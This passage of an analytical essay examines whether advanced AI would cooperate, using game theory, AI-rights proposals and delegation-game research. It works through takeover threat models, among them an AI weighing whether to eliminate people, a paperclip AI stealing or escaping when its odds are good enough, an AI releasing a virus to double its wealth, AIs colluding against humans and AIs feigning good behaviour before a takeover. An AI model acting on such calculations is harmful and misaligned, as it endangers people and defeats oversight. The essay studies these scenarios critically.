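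But the AI might also meet an agent that it could have fought off if it hadn't spent resources on the weak. If the probability of this is *q*, sparing people is worthwhile only when *p* exceeds *q* by roughly *c* or more. Agents that would destroy everyone or spare everyone don't affect the choice. So besides a small chance of meeting a merciful agent, the AI needs some reason to think that mercy is more likely to save it than to weaken it.

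The author and a critic in the comments debated this doubt through a fable. The author said that lions should be kind to gazelles because there may be dragons that punish cruelty. The critic answered that some lions won't believe in dragons, and those lions will eat more gazelles and raise more cubs. The author replied that a cosmic lion has to plan for billions of years and can't easily rule out a dragon that it might not meet until the end of that time.

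Another commenter asked about an agent that knew it was the strongest in the universe. It would have nothing to fear, and so no reason to follow the rule. If the second-strongest agent knew this, it couldn't expect a reward for its own mercy, so it would have no reason to follow the rule either. The same reasoning would apply to each weaker agent in turn. The author replied that no agent could be sure of its rank. The commenter accepted many of the author's points but doubted that every powerful civilisation would have adopted the rule, since one that seized whatever it could might have grown faster than one that made room for the weak.

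The rule might also leave people out, because powerful AIs could agree to protect only those above a certain level of power. The author argued that these AIs would then risk being excluded by a stronger group that set a higher level. But they might set the level low enough to include every agent that can travel between stars and still exclude people. Another commenter asked whether people reliably trade with mosquitoes or buffalo.

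The argument works only if the agent cares about the distant future and can't be sure it is the strongest. There must also be stronger agents who can find out how others treated the weak and who want to reward mercy. We have no evidence about whether such agents exist or what they would want.

### Usefulness that nobody foresaw

The weaker party may turn out to be useful in ways that neither side expected. In a thought experiment from an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, bees in 10,000 BC see humans becoming powerful and fear that humans will wipe them out. They don't know that people will one day protect them because crops need pollinating. An AI might similarly find a use for people, or might keep them in case it found one later.

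The essay also describes gelada monkeys in Ethiopia, which let wolves wander close to their young. The wolves could easily eat the young monkeys but instead hunt rodents, which are easier to find near the herd. The monkeys may gain some protection from other predators. A strong animal can therefore benefit from sparing a weak one, with no agreement between them.

In both cases the stronger party has no cheaper way to get the benefit. If small robots could pollinate crops for less than it costs to keep bees, farmers would lose this reason to protect them. An AI that kept people for possible future uses might not need many of them, or need them alive. Soares suggests that it might store scans of human brains in case it met aliens who would pay for them. The AI would then be trading with the aliens, and the people it had scanned would already be dead.

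The essay argues that greater ability shouldn't make an AI more likely to destroy people, because it would also make avoiding them or cooperating with them easier. But greater ability needn't make all of these easier to the same degree. If an AI needed 100 units of resources to eliminate people and 10 to stay out of their way, it would stay out of their way. If greater ability cut the first figure to 1 and the second only to 5, the AI would do better to eliminate them, even though avoiding them had also become easier.

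The essay acknowledges that indifference can be deadly too. People have no quarrel with most rainforest species, but have destroyed many of them by clearing land. Being useful would therefore protect people only if the agent either needs something only they can provide, or is patient and uncertain enough to spend resources on keeping them. If neither is true, people's safety depends on the agent having no other use for the space they occupy.

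### Legal rights as a basis for trade

Another kind of reply concerns AI systems that are not yet strong enough to take whatever they want. An AI is currently its owner's property, so if it has goals of its own, it has no lawful way to pursue them. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) argues that this gives it a reason to deceive people or escape. If it could own property and make contracts, it might do better by trading openly.

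His example is a machine of roughly human ability that wants paperclips. If people catch it stealing, they may switch it off, and then it gets no more paperclips. Suppose a successful theft would bring it 100 paperclips and a failed one none. If the machine has no right to own anything, honest work brings it nothing, so it will steal even if its chance of success is tiny. If it can earn 30 paperclips by lawful trade, it will steal only if its chance of success is above 30 per cent.

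Salib and Goldstein (2026) develop this idea with game theory in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They begin with a game in which people and AIs can either attack each other or leave each other alone. The first number in each cell is people's payoff.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **People leave AIs alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

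This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each side has a reason to attack even though both would prefer peace. A contract not to fight wouldn't help, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

A right not to be switched off might not be enough either. Suppose people can get 5,000 by exploiting an AI that doesn't resist, and they let it keep 1,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by attacking, which would get it 1,000. People keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if exploiting the AI yielded only 3,999, people couldn't give it more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000. Salib and Goldstein think such rights are fragile because they benefit one side only at the other's expense.

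One proposal is to give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. An AI could then develop a vaccine in return for time on someone's computers, and a court could enforce the deal. Suppose each such exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a successful surprise attack. An attack would end the trading, so both sides have a reason to keep the peace.

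The two sides' patience matters more than this suggests. Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of their simple model and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges before cooperation became the better choice. But if each exchange counts for 0.999 times as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − 0.999) = 3,000, which is less than 5,000. For the series to be worth more than 5,000, each exchange must count for more than 0.9994 times as much as the one before. An agent that trades every day can therefore discount the future by up to about 20 per cent a year and still prefer peace, while one that trades once a month can discount it by only about 0.7 per cent a year.

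Each side also has to trust the other. If people expect an attack, they get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trying to trade, so mutual attack is still a stable outcome. Suppose the two sides expect 2,000 exchanges, worth a total of 6,000 to each side. If the chance that the other side will trade is *t*, trading is worth 6,000*t* and attacking is worth 5,000*t* + 1,000(1 − *t*). Trading is better only when *t* is above one half.

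Salib and Goldstein cite a study of Indian cities as evidence that trade promotes peace. It found less religious conflict today in cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the idea that trade can change how groups treat each other, but the groups were all human, and none could have replaced the others with machines.

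The model has the same weakness as Waser's comparison. The winner of a war gets a fixed 5,000 while the gains from trade keep growing, but a victorious AI could go on profiting from what it had seized. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of moderate power, for which a war would be risky. They think comparative advantage could keep people useful long after AIs surpass them at every task, but accept that these rights would no longer keep people safe once people had nothing left to offer.

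Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Barnett with a different objection. An AI that can own property can make more paperclips than one that can't, but one that can also release a deadly virus might make still more. He imagines an AI that could double its wealth if the people it works with died, and that has a 40 per cent chance of being caught. If it loses everything when caught, its expected wealth after releasing the virus is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its present wealth, so an AI whose utility is proportional to its wealth would release it. An AI whose utility is the square root of its wealth wouldn't, because its expected utility would be 0.6 × √2, or about 0.85, times its present utility. Legal rights therefore do more to prevent such attacks by agents with diminishing returns to wealth.

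Barnett pointed out that rational parties can usually find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Byrnes answered that the settlement might be extortion, with people paying the AI not to release the virus and then facing a larger demand five minutes later. He also argued that several AIs could all gain by agreeing among themselves to kill people and divide their property. Barnett accepts that rights wouldn't restrain an AI that wanted to steal for its own sake, but he thinks few possible agents have such goals. However, the AIs in Byrnes's examples only need to want resources and have a good enough chance of getting away with taking them.

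Some supporters of AI rights think refusing AIs rights is more dangerous than granting them. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that AIs without rights would have a reason to fake good behaviour while they planned a takeover. Critics worry that rights would prevent people from switching off a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers that the law already balances one person's rights against another's, and could allow an off-switch if people had to follow a fair procedure before using it. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that people can take an AI offline for a while without permanently harming it. Still, the paperclip maker gets no paperclips while it is off. If it expected to spend half its time switched off, its lawful earnings would fall from 30 paperclips to 15, and it would steal whenever its chance of success was above 15 per cent.

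Rights can also shift the balance of power that they depend on. The paperclip maker obeys the law as long as its chance of getting away with theft is below 30 per cent. But it can spend its lawful earnings on more computers, better lawyers and friends in government. If these raise its chance of getting away with theft from 10 per cent to 40 per cent, while its lawful income stays the same, it will gain more by stealing.

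## What greater intelligence adds, and what it cannot

Many agents would benefit from cooperating but fail to do so, like the two farmers who both overpump their shared water. Greater intelligence could help them cooperate in several ways, but only because cooperation would already benefit them all.

### Understanding what others want

Dafoe and colleagues divide the abilities that help agents cooperate into understanding others, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions such as norms and legal systems. Most deals, including Bill and Jack's trade, depend on understanding the other party.

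The same knowledge can help an agent exploit others. Someone who knows what Rosa can't do without also knows what to threaten. Dafoe and colleagues warn that some cooperative abilities are closely related to coercive ones, and that an agent may have trouble learning one without the other.

### Repeated play

Suppose Rosa and Tom have no contract and decide each season how much water to pump. As before, each gets 2 if both hold back and 1 if both overpump. If only one overpumps, that farmer gets 3 and the other gets 0.

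Each farmer could follow a rule that game theorists call *grim trigger*: hold back as long as both have always held back, and after any overpumping, overpump for ever. Let δ again be the weight a farmer gives to each season relative to the one before. If both follow the rule, Tom gets

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

If he overpumps now, he gets 3 this season and 1 in every later season:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

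Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that Tom does at least as well by holding back when

2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

So the threat works if the next season counts at least half as much as this one. By cheating, Tom gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later season. When δ is 1/2, those losses are worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, which equals his gain. The threat is also credible, because once Rosa expects Tom to overpump forever, she does best to overpump too.

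A low δ can reflect doubt about the future as well as impatience. If Tom cares equally about all seasons but thinks there is a 60 per cent chance each year that he will never deal with Rosa again, his δ is 0.4 and he will cheat.

The *folk theorem* generalises this result. If players are patient enough and the game has no known end, they can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each of them more than the worst payoff the others could force on them. But overpumping every season can also persist, because neither farmer gains by being the only one to stop. So the theorem shows that cooperation is possible, without showing that patient players will choose it.

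The calculation assumes that Rosa notices cheating at once. If she takes two seasons to notice, Tom gets 3 twice before she punishes him, and the condition becomes δ² ≥ 1/2, so δ must be at least about 0.71. Greater skill might help Rosa detect cheating sooner, but it might also help Tom hide it. Vincent Conitzer, in *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, describes simulations in which news of cheating took time to spread through a social network. As the conditions changed, the networks switched abruptly from complete defection to complete cooperation.

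Clever agents can also link separate dealings. Conitzer's example is two people who serve together on two committees, where the chair has more to gain by cheating. Suppose that on each committee both get 2 per meeting if they cooperate and 1 if they both cheat, while cheating alone gets the chair 4 and the other member 2.5. With δ at 0.6, cooperating on one committee is worth 2/0.4 = 5. The chair can get 4 + 0.6/0.4 = 5.5 by cheating, so cooperation breaks down. But if each person chairs one committee, and cheating on either ends cooperation on both, each gets 6.5 + 3 = 9.5 by cheating on both and 10 by cooperating, so they can cooperate on both. They couldn't if one person chaired both committees.

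However, patience is a preference, not a skill. A brilliant agent with a δ of 0.3 could calculate exactly how much it would lose later by cheating, and would still cheat.

Better reasoning can prevent cooperation. Suppose both farmers know that they will deal with each other for exactly ten seasons. In the tenth, they have no future cooperation to protect, so both overpump. Since nothing they do in the ninth can change that, they overpump then too, and the same argument applies to each earlier season, back to the first. Farmers who didn't think so far ahead might limit their pumping for years.

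### Promises and programs

An agent that can make binding promises doesn't need repeated dealings to cooperate. Conitzer and Dafoe et al. both use the example of a driver who is waiting for a parking space and blocking the car behind. In Conitzer's version, if the waiting driver stays put, that driver gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the waiting driver moves aside, the other can drive past, which gives the waiting driver 4 and the other 1, or steal the space, which gives the waiting driver 0 and the other 3. The other driver would steal the space, so the waiting driver stays put. If the other driver could make a binding promise to drive past, both would gain 1.

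A contract usually needs a court to enforce it, but two computer programs might be able to bind themselves by showing each other their code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in 2004. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) sets out the definition. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. Two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

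For example, Rosa and Tom could each submit a program that holds back if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise overpumps. Both programs hold back, so each farmer gets 2. If Tom submits anything else, Rosa's program overpumps and he gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore stable even if they play only once. But two programs that always overpump are also an equilibrium.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes these early programs as brittle, because they depend on their code matching exactly. If Tom's program had an extra space, the two programs would overpump even though they followed the same rule.

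Later programs avoid this problem. One searches for a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Duclaux and colleagues cite a proof by Andrew Critch and his co-authors that two copies of this program cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will.

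Caspar Oesterheld's version, which Conitzer also describes, cooperates with a small fixed probability and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. When two copies play each other, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on. Eventually one of these simulations cooperates without running another, and each earlier one copies it and cooperates too. Against a program that always defects, it rarely cooperates, so it loses little.

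Agents can also bind themselves gradually. In a scheme by Yuan Deng and Conitzer, one player first commits to cooperating with 40 per cent probability. If the second player refuses to make a similar commitment, the first player defects the other 60 per cent of the time. The second then gets at most 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, less than the 2 available from full cooperation. The players can keep taking turns committing until they both cooperate.

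Greater ability could help agents write such programs and understand each other's. But an agent also has to know that the code it reads is the code that will run, since a dishonest agent could show one program and run another.

### Reasoning about similar agents

Superrationality, an idea the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter put forward in the 1980s, might also let agents cooperate without promises or future dealings. Suppose Rosa and Tom know that they are equally rational and face the same choice. Whatever reasoning leads Rosa to her choice should lead Tom to the same one. They will therefore both hold back and get 2, or both overpump and get 1, so Rosa should hold back.

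The usual objection is that Rosa's choice doesn't cause Tom's. If he has already decided, she gets 1 more by overpumping, whatever he decided. Under *causal decision theory*, agents consider only what their choice causes, so Rosa should overpump. Under *evidential decision theory*, they consider what they should expect given each choice. Since Rosa's choice is evidence about Tom's, holding back can then be the better choice.

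Conitzer asks what an agent should do when its twin almost always makes the same choice. Suppose Rosa thinks Tom will match her choice with probability *q*, whichever she chooses. She expects 2*q* if she holds back and *q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 − 2*q* if she overpumps. Under evidential decision theory, she should hold back when *q* is above 3/4.

Similarity matters more here than intelligence. Two copies of a simple program may make the same choice more reliably than two brilliant agents with different designs. Greater intelligence would help if it led agents to the same theory of rational choice, or helped them recognise that they already shared one.

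### Why strictly opposed agents still gain nothing

The water game becomes strictly opposed if Rosa and Tom are spiteful enough. Suppose again that each farmer's utility is their own payoff minus *s* times the other's. If both hold back, each gets a utility of 2 − 2*s*. If both overpump, each gets 1 − *s*. A farmer who overpumps alone gets 3.

With grim trigger, cheating now brings a gain of 1 + 2*s* this season and a loss of 1 − *s* in every later season. The farmers can therefore sustain cooperation only when

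δ ≥ (1 + 2*s*)/(2 + *s*).

| Spite (*s*) | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

At *s* = 1, the farmers' preferences are strictly opposed. Each gets 0 whether both hold back or both overpump, so the threat of endless overpumping deters neither of them. No agent that cares even slightly less about the next season than about this one would cooperate.

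The other methods fail for the same reason. Two matching programs could make both farmers hold back, but each farmer would still get 0. A superrational farmer who expected her twin to copy her would get 0 whether she held back or overpumped. If she thought there was any chance he would choose differently, she would do better to overpump. Learning more about Tom might help Rosa beat him, but it couldn't help them both.

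The same is true of any two strictly opposed agents. Whatever strategies, promises or programs they use, the result is an outcome or a lottery over outcomes, and none of these benefits both agents.

### Delegation games

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, measure preferences and abilities separately, using four scales that run from 0 to 1. They study people (*principals*) who each hand a task to a machine (an *agent*). The machines then interact with one another.

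| Measure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Individual alignment | How closely an agent's preferences match its principal's |
| Individual capability | How well an agent pursues its own preferences, given what the others do |
| Collective alignment | How closely the agents' preferences match one another |
| Collective capability | How far the agents avoid the losses that come from each pursuing its own preferences |

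Sourbut and colleagues first put all utility functions on a common scale so that preferences can be compared. Individual alignment is 1 minus half the distance between an agent's rescaled utilities and its principal's, so it is 1 when their preferences are identical and 0 when they are opposite. Collective alignment is 1 minus the agents' average distance from their combined utility, with more weight on agents that have stronger preferences.

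In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. A car alone on the motorway gets a utility of 6, and a car alone on the beach road gets 2. If both take the motorway, each gets 3, and if both take the beach road, each gets 0. Subtracting 3 from each utility and dividing by 3 rescales them to run from −1 to 1. When the cars take different roads, they then get 1 and −1/3, which average 1/3, so each is 2/3 away from the average. This is the furthest either car gets from the average in any outcome, and using it as the distance gives a collective alignment of 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

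Collective capability concerns *welfare*, which here means the agents' average utility. Let *w*₀ be the welfare in the worst equilibrium, an outcome in which no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. Let *w*\* be the highest welfare the agents can achieve. If each agent makes the best choice given what the others do, a collective capability of *C* means that they reach a welfare of at least

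*w*₀ + *C*(*w*\* − *w*₀).

Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so in the only equilibrium both take the motorway and welfare is 3. The best possible welfare is 4, when they take different roads. With *C* at 0.5, they would therefore reach at least 3.5. But higher welfare doesn't always benefit both cars. If one car always takes the beach road, it gets 2 instead of 3. Both could gain by tossing a coin for the motorway each day, which would give each 4 on average.

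Sourbut and colleagues show that any level of one measure can occur with any level of the others, so a machine can pursue its own goals very well and still belong to a group that cooperates badly. They also use a prisoner's dilemma to show that principals can lose almost all the available welfare even if every agent is perfectly skilled and wants exactly what its principal wants.

Agents can also fail to cooperate when they want nearly the same thing. Conitzer gives a similar example, in which two agents each provide part of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. Both care mainly about the quality of the whole service, which is determined by the lower of the two choices, but the agent that provides the lower quality gets a small bonus. If both choose 100, each gets 111. An agent that drops to 90 gets 112, so the other has a reason to drop to 80, and so on. The only stable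 outcome is for both to choose 0, which leaves each with 11.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that, in their version, adding options brings the agents' preferences arbitrarily close to perfect agreement while the share of welfare the agents lose approaches 100 per cent. Conitzer asks whether people's limited reasoning protects them from such traps, since someone who didn't work through all the steps might choose 100.

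For any shortfall in skill, however small, Sourbut and colleagues construct a game in which perfectly skilled agents get everything they want, while agents with that shortfall can end up with almost nothing. So greater individual skill can make cooperation succeed in some games but have no effect on it in others.

They also prove limits on how much welfare is lost. The *ideal* welfare is what the agents would have if each could get its favourite outcome at once. For the cars this is 6, because each would have the motorway to itself. The gap between the ideal welfare and the best achievable welfare can't exceed a multiple of 1 minus collective alignment. Agreement between the agents therefore raises the best achievable welfare, and their capabilities determine how close they come to it.

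Sourbut and colleagues generated random games with about ten outcomes each. They varied one measure at a time, keeping the others at 0.9, and made 25 games at each step. The principals' average welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in such small games. The general pattern also appeared in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes.

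In another experiment, they tried to estimate the four measures from a limited number of observed outcomes. They could estimate alignment much more accurately than capability, because an observer may never see what more capable agents would have achieved.

These experiments used random payoffs, not real AI systems. Collective capability is also defined by the welfare that agents achieve, whatever method they use. The finding that more collective capability raises welfare therefore doesn't tell us whether more intelligent agents would have more of it.

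### Private information

Clifton and colleagues trace costly conflicts between rational agents to private information, an inability to make commitments, and failures to coordinate. For example, a country that doesn't know its rival's strength may demand a lot because the rival will probably give in, and end up in a war both would rather have avoided.

Private information can also prevent an ordinary sale. Suppose a seller values an item at *c* and a buyer values it at *v*. Each knows their own value, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. They can both gain from a sale whenever *v* is greater than *c*, and their total gain is *v* − *c*.

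Suppose the buyer and seller each write down a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Two honest people would write down their true values and never miss a worthwhile trade. But a buyer who writes a slightly lower price will pay less if they trade, and he risks losing only trades that would have gained him little. The seller has a similar reason to ask for more. In one equilibrium, a buyer who values the item at *v* writes 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and a seller who values it at *c* writes 2*c*/3 + 1/4, so they trade only when *v* is at least 1/4 greater than *c*. If the item is worth 0.5 to the seller and 0.7 to the buyer, she asks for about 0.58 and he offers 0.55, so they don't trade and miss a combined gain of 0.2.

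No other bargaining procedure would give the buyer and seller more in total on average, unless an outsider subsidised the trade or someone could force them to take part. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983. The argument for this example has four steps.

1. A buyer can always behave as if his value were lower. To remove his reason to do so, the procedure has to let buyers with higher values keep more profit. Adding up these amounts over all possible buyers gives an average profit of at least 1 − *v* per trade.
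2. By the same reasoning, the seller has to keep an average profit of at least *c* per trade.
3. Together they need 1 − *v* + *c*, which is 1 minus the gap between their values. But a trade produces only the gap itself. The average gap in the trades they make must therefore be at least 1/2.
4. If they made every worthwhile trade, the average gap would be only 1/3. They can raise it at the lowest cost by giving up the trades with the smallest gaps. If they refuse all trades with a gap below *t*, the average is (1 + 2*t*)/3, which reaches 1/2 when *t* is 1/4.

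If they made every worthwhile trade, their average total gain would be 1/6. The best procedure gives them 9/64, about 84 per cent of that. They miss about 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades, but these are the ones with the smallest gains.

The buyer and seller already reason perfectly, so greater intelligence wouldn't recover the remaining 5/32. They would need a way to prove what the item is worth to each of them. If they could do that and had agreed to split any gain equally, the buyer who values the item at 0.7 and the seller who values it at 0.5 would trade at 0.6.

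Sometimes people reveal all their private information simply because they can prove it. A buyer who values the item at only 0.1 wants to prove it, because the seller then can't expect them to pay more. Once these buyers have done so, the seller can assume that those who stay silent have higher values. The buyers with the next-lowest values then want to prove theirs, and so on up the scale. Economists call this *unravelling*.

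But a buyer may also fear that the seller will use the proof to charge him all he can pay. Clifton and colleagues describe a military version, in which a country can't prove its strength without revealing a secret technology. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study agents that can reveal information on condition that the other side commits to a particular agreement. The country could then reveal its strength only to a rival that had committed not to misuse the secret. Clifton and colleagues also suggest that AI systems could let copies of themselves inspect each other and report back only what the negotiators need to know. When agents can disclose and commit conditionally in this way, at least one equilibrium wastes none of the possible gains.

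### Promises that agents can't bind themselves to keep

Two countries may agree on every fact and still fight if one of them is becoming stronger. Suppose they dispute a territory worth 1 to each, and a war would destroy 20 per cent of it. Country A has a 60 per cent chance of winning today, so it expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from attacking. Next year its chance will be only 30 per cent. Country B will then expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from a war, so it won't leave A more than 0.44. A therefore does better by attacking now than by waiting.

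B would promise A half the territory today, because B expects only 0.32 from a war now. But next year B would expect 0.56 from a war and only 0.50 from keeping its promise, so it would fight. A knows this, so A can't rely on the promise unless B can commit to keeping it. Clifton and colleagues suggest that B could also commit not to become much stronger. The problem of unreliable promises may be especially serious between people and AI systems, because AI abilities can grow quickly.

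### Incompatible commitments and threats

Agents that can bind themselves may make incompatible commitments. Suppose Rosa and Tom are dividing 1 unit of water, and each can commit in advance to demanding 0.4 or 0.6 units. If both demand 0.4, they split the remainder equally and get 0.5 each. If one demands 0.6 and the other 0.4, each gets what they demanded. If both demand 0.6, they reach no deal and get nothing.

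If Rosa thinks Tom will demand 40 per cent with probability *p*, she expects 0.6*p* from demanding 60 per cent and 0.5*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) from demanding 40. Demanding 60 is better when *p* is above 0.8. If both farmers think there is a 90 per cent chance that the other will demand 40, both demand 60 and lose everything, even though neither has made an error of logic. If their commitments had been less firm, they could have backed down and reached a deal.

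Commitment can also make threats more dangerous. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) recounts Schelling's 1956 argument that a bargainer could benefit from an irreversible commitment that served as a threat. Tom's threat to start a feud unless Rosa lets him flood her land needs such a commitment. Without it, she can ignore him, because a feud would lower his own payoff from 5 to 2. Even with it, he gains nothing by threatening her if he knows she has already bound herself never to give in. If both bind themselves before either knows what the other has done, they end up in the feud.

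Clifton and colleagues therefore doubt that making agents better at commitment always reduces conflict. If threats became more believable, agents might make more of them, and the harm from the threats they carried out could outweigh the benefits of stronger commitments.

Agents could prepare for such clashes by agreeing on a fallback, such as another round of bargaining if their commitments are incompatible. Researchers also study *safe Pareto improvements*, which change how agents bargain without leaving any of them worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done. One proposal is to give an AI system a *surrogate goal*, so that it responds to a threat of something harmless, such as simulating clouds, just as it would to a threat against what its owner values. If someone then carries out the threat, they simulate clouds instead of hurting anyone.

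*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, cites conditions under which agents would all choose the same improvement, leaving none worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. According to the agenda, these results rest on assumptions that researchers still need to relax or better understand.

### Disagreement about what is fair

Agents may fail to reach a deal even when they all want a fair one. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two players who want to go to the same concert. If both hear Bach, the first player gets a payoff of 4 and the second gets 1. If both hear Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they go to different concerts, each gets 0.

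Bach gives the players 4 and 1, which is the highest total. Stravinsky gives them 2 each, which is best for whoever gets less. Nash's rule is to maximise the product of the payoffs, which here means tossing a coin between the two concerts. The coin toss gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, for a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert alone. If one player insists on the highest total and the other on equality, they can fail to agree and both miss out on a concert.

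If the payoffs were (3, 2) for one concert and (2, 3) for the other, a fair coin toss would satisfy every impartial rule. Impartial rules can conflict here because the payoffs are asymmetric, and greater intelligence doesn't obviously resolve the conflict. Two philosophers may understand all the arguments about fairness and still disagree.

Stastny and colleagues tested this problem by training AI agents separately and then pairing them. In repeated games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the prisoner's dilemma, agents that had not trained together usually cooperated. In games like the concert example, they did slightly worse with unfamiliar partners that followed the same idea of fairness, and much worse with partners that followed a different idea. In a game about collecting coins, some agents mistook their partner's attempt at fairness for cheating and punished it.

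The researchers then gave each agent a list of acceptable rules. If an agent noticed that its partner was following a different rule, it picked again from its own list before considering punishment. In the concert game, the agents now failed to coordinate only when their lists had no rule in common.

But flexible agents are easier to exploit. An agent that accepts either the highest total or a more equal division will get the more equal division if its partner accepts only that. This gives each agent a reason to accept fewer rules, and if both do so, they may have no rule in common. The experiments assumed that each agent knew its partner's payoffs, which real agents may try to hide.

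### Whether greater ability removes these obstacles

Some researchers expect very advanced AI systems to overcome most of these problems. Allan Dafoe coined the name *super-cooperative AGI hypothesis* for the idea that sufficiently advanced AI systems will be extremely good at cooperating with one another. The hypothesis doesn't cover their dealings with people, whom agreements between AI systems might exclude or harm.

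The argument for expecting more intelligent agents to cooperate is that conflict wastes resources, so agents that are clever enough should find a way to share what they would have wasted. For example, two AI systems that disagreed about who would win a war could simulate it and divide the resources according to the result. Or they could fight over 1 per cent of the resources and let the outcome decide who gets the rest. If fighting destroys a fifth of whatever they fight over, they would lose 0.2 per cent of the total instead of 20 per cent. They might also be able to check each other's intentions by inspecting each other's code, or build a new system that carries out their agreement.

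All these schemes require the loser to accept the result, so they depend on binding commitments. Clifton and colleagues give several reasons why AI systems might still fight. An AI that spent time making itself easier to inspect could fall behind a rival that didn't. AI systems might also become able to start destructive wars before they learned to inspect each other. And a large civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so many details that others could discover it only through simulations that need a lot of computing power.

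The first two of these reasons might apply only for a limited period, so very advanced systems could still cooperate well in the end, though a war during that period could do permanent damage. The third reason might never go away, because civilisations could become harder to understand as fast as their rivals got better at understanding them.

Incompatible commitments are harder to dismiss, because an agent may have to commit itself before it knows what others have committed to. If Rosa and Tom could read each other's plans before either was bound, they could avoid both demanding 60 per cent. If they had already bound themselves to those demands without a fallback, they would only learn from the plans that they had no deal.

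## Whether cooperation would produce a shared goal

Two agents can find a good deal and trust each other to keep it while still having their own final goals. Waser's conclusion would follow only if they also started serving a single goal. They might agree on one because doing so gets each agent more of what it already wants. Or competition might eliminate agents whose goals make them bad partners, until the survivors want much the same things.

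### Acting jointly, compromising and wanting the same thing

People who predict a shared goal may mean different things. Suppose again that one machine wants only paperclips and another wants only staples. They could act jointly, for example by running a steelworks and dividing the steel. They could agree to pursue a *compromise goal*, a weighted sum of their utility functions. Or each could come to want both paperclips and staples for their own sake, so that both machines had the same final goal.

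These outcomes may look alike while both machines are strong, but they differ if the staple maker loses all power to help or harm the paperclip maker.

| Outcome | What the paperclip maker does next |
|---|---|
| Acting jointly | It stops sharing steel, because sharing no longer gets it more paperclips. |
| Compromise goal | It goes on making staples only if something still binds it to the agreement. |
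| Same final goal | It goes on making staples because it wants them. |

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions, a joint goal has to be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Suppose Rosa and Tom build a machine to run both their farms. The theorem applies if all three agree on the probabilities and each prefers whichever option has the higher expected utility. The machine must also be indifferent between two options when both farmers are, and prefer an option when one farmer prefers it and the other doesn't mind.

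The machine must then rank outcomes by

*w*·*u*₁ + (1 − *w*)·*u*₂,

where *u*₁ is Rosa's utility, *u*₂ is Tom's, and *w* is a number between 0 and 1. The argument has four steps.

1. If two options give Rosa the same utility and also give Tom the same utility, both farmers are indifferent, so the machine is too. Its utility therefore depends only on *u*₁ and *u*₂.
2. A coin toss between two outcomes is worth the average of those outcomes to Rosa, to Tom and to the machine. So when *u*₁ and *u*₂ are halfway between their values in two outcomes, the machine's utility must be halfway too. The same holds for lotteries with other odds.
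3. Only one kind of formula has this property: a fixed multiple of *u*₁ plus a fixed multiple of *u*₂, plus a constant.
4. Both multiples are positive, because the machine prefers anything that benefits one farmer at no cost to the other. Dropping the constant and rescaling the multiples so that they add up to 1 doesn't change how the machine ranks outcomes.

The theorem describes the goal of such a machine if the farmers build one. It gives them no reason to build it and doesn't specify what *w* should be.

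### What sets the weights

Tomasik's example of ecologists and animal welfarists shows that the weights matter a great deal. Each side expects a utility of 50 from racing to build the first AGI, and the possible compromises lie on the curve *E* = 100 − *W*²/100, where *E* is the ecologists' utility and *W* is the welfarists'. Suppose they agree to build a machine that maximizes *wW* + (1 − *w*)*E*. For *w* up to two thirds, it will choose the point where *W* is 50*w*/(1 − *w*).

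| Weight on the welfarists | Welfarists get | Ecologists get |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 33 | 89 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 75 |
| 0.55 | 61 | 63 |
| 0.60 | 75 | 44 |

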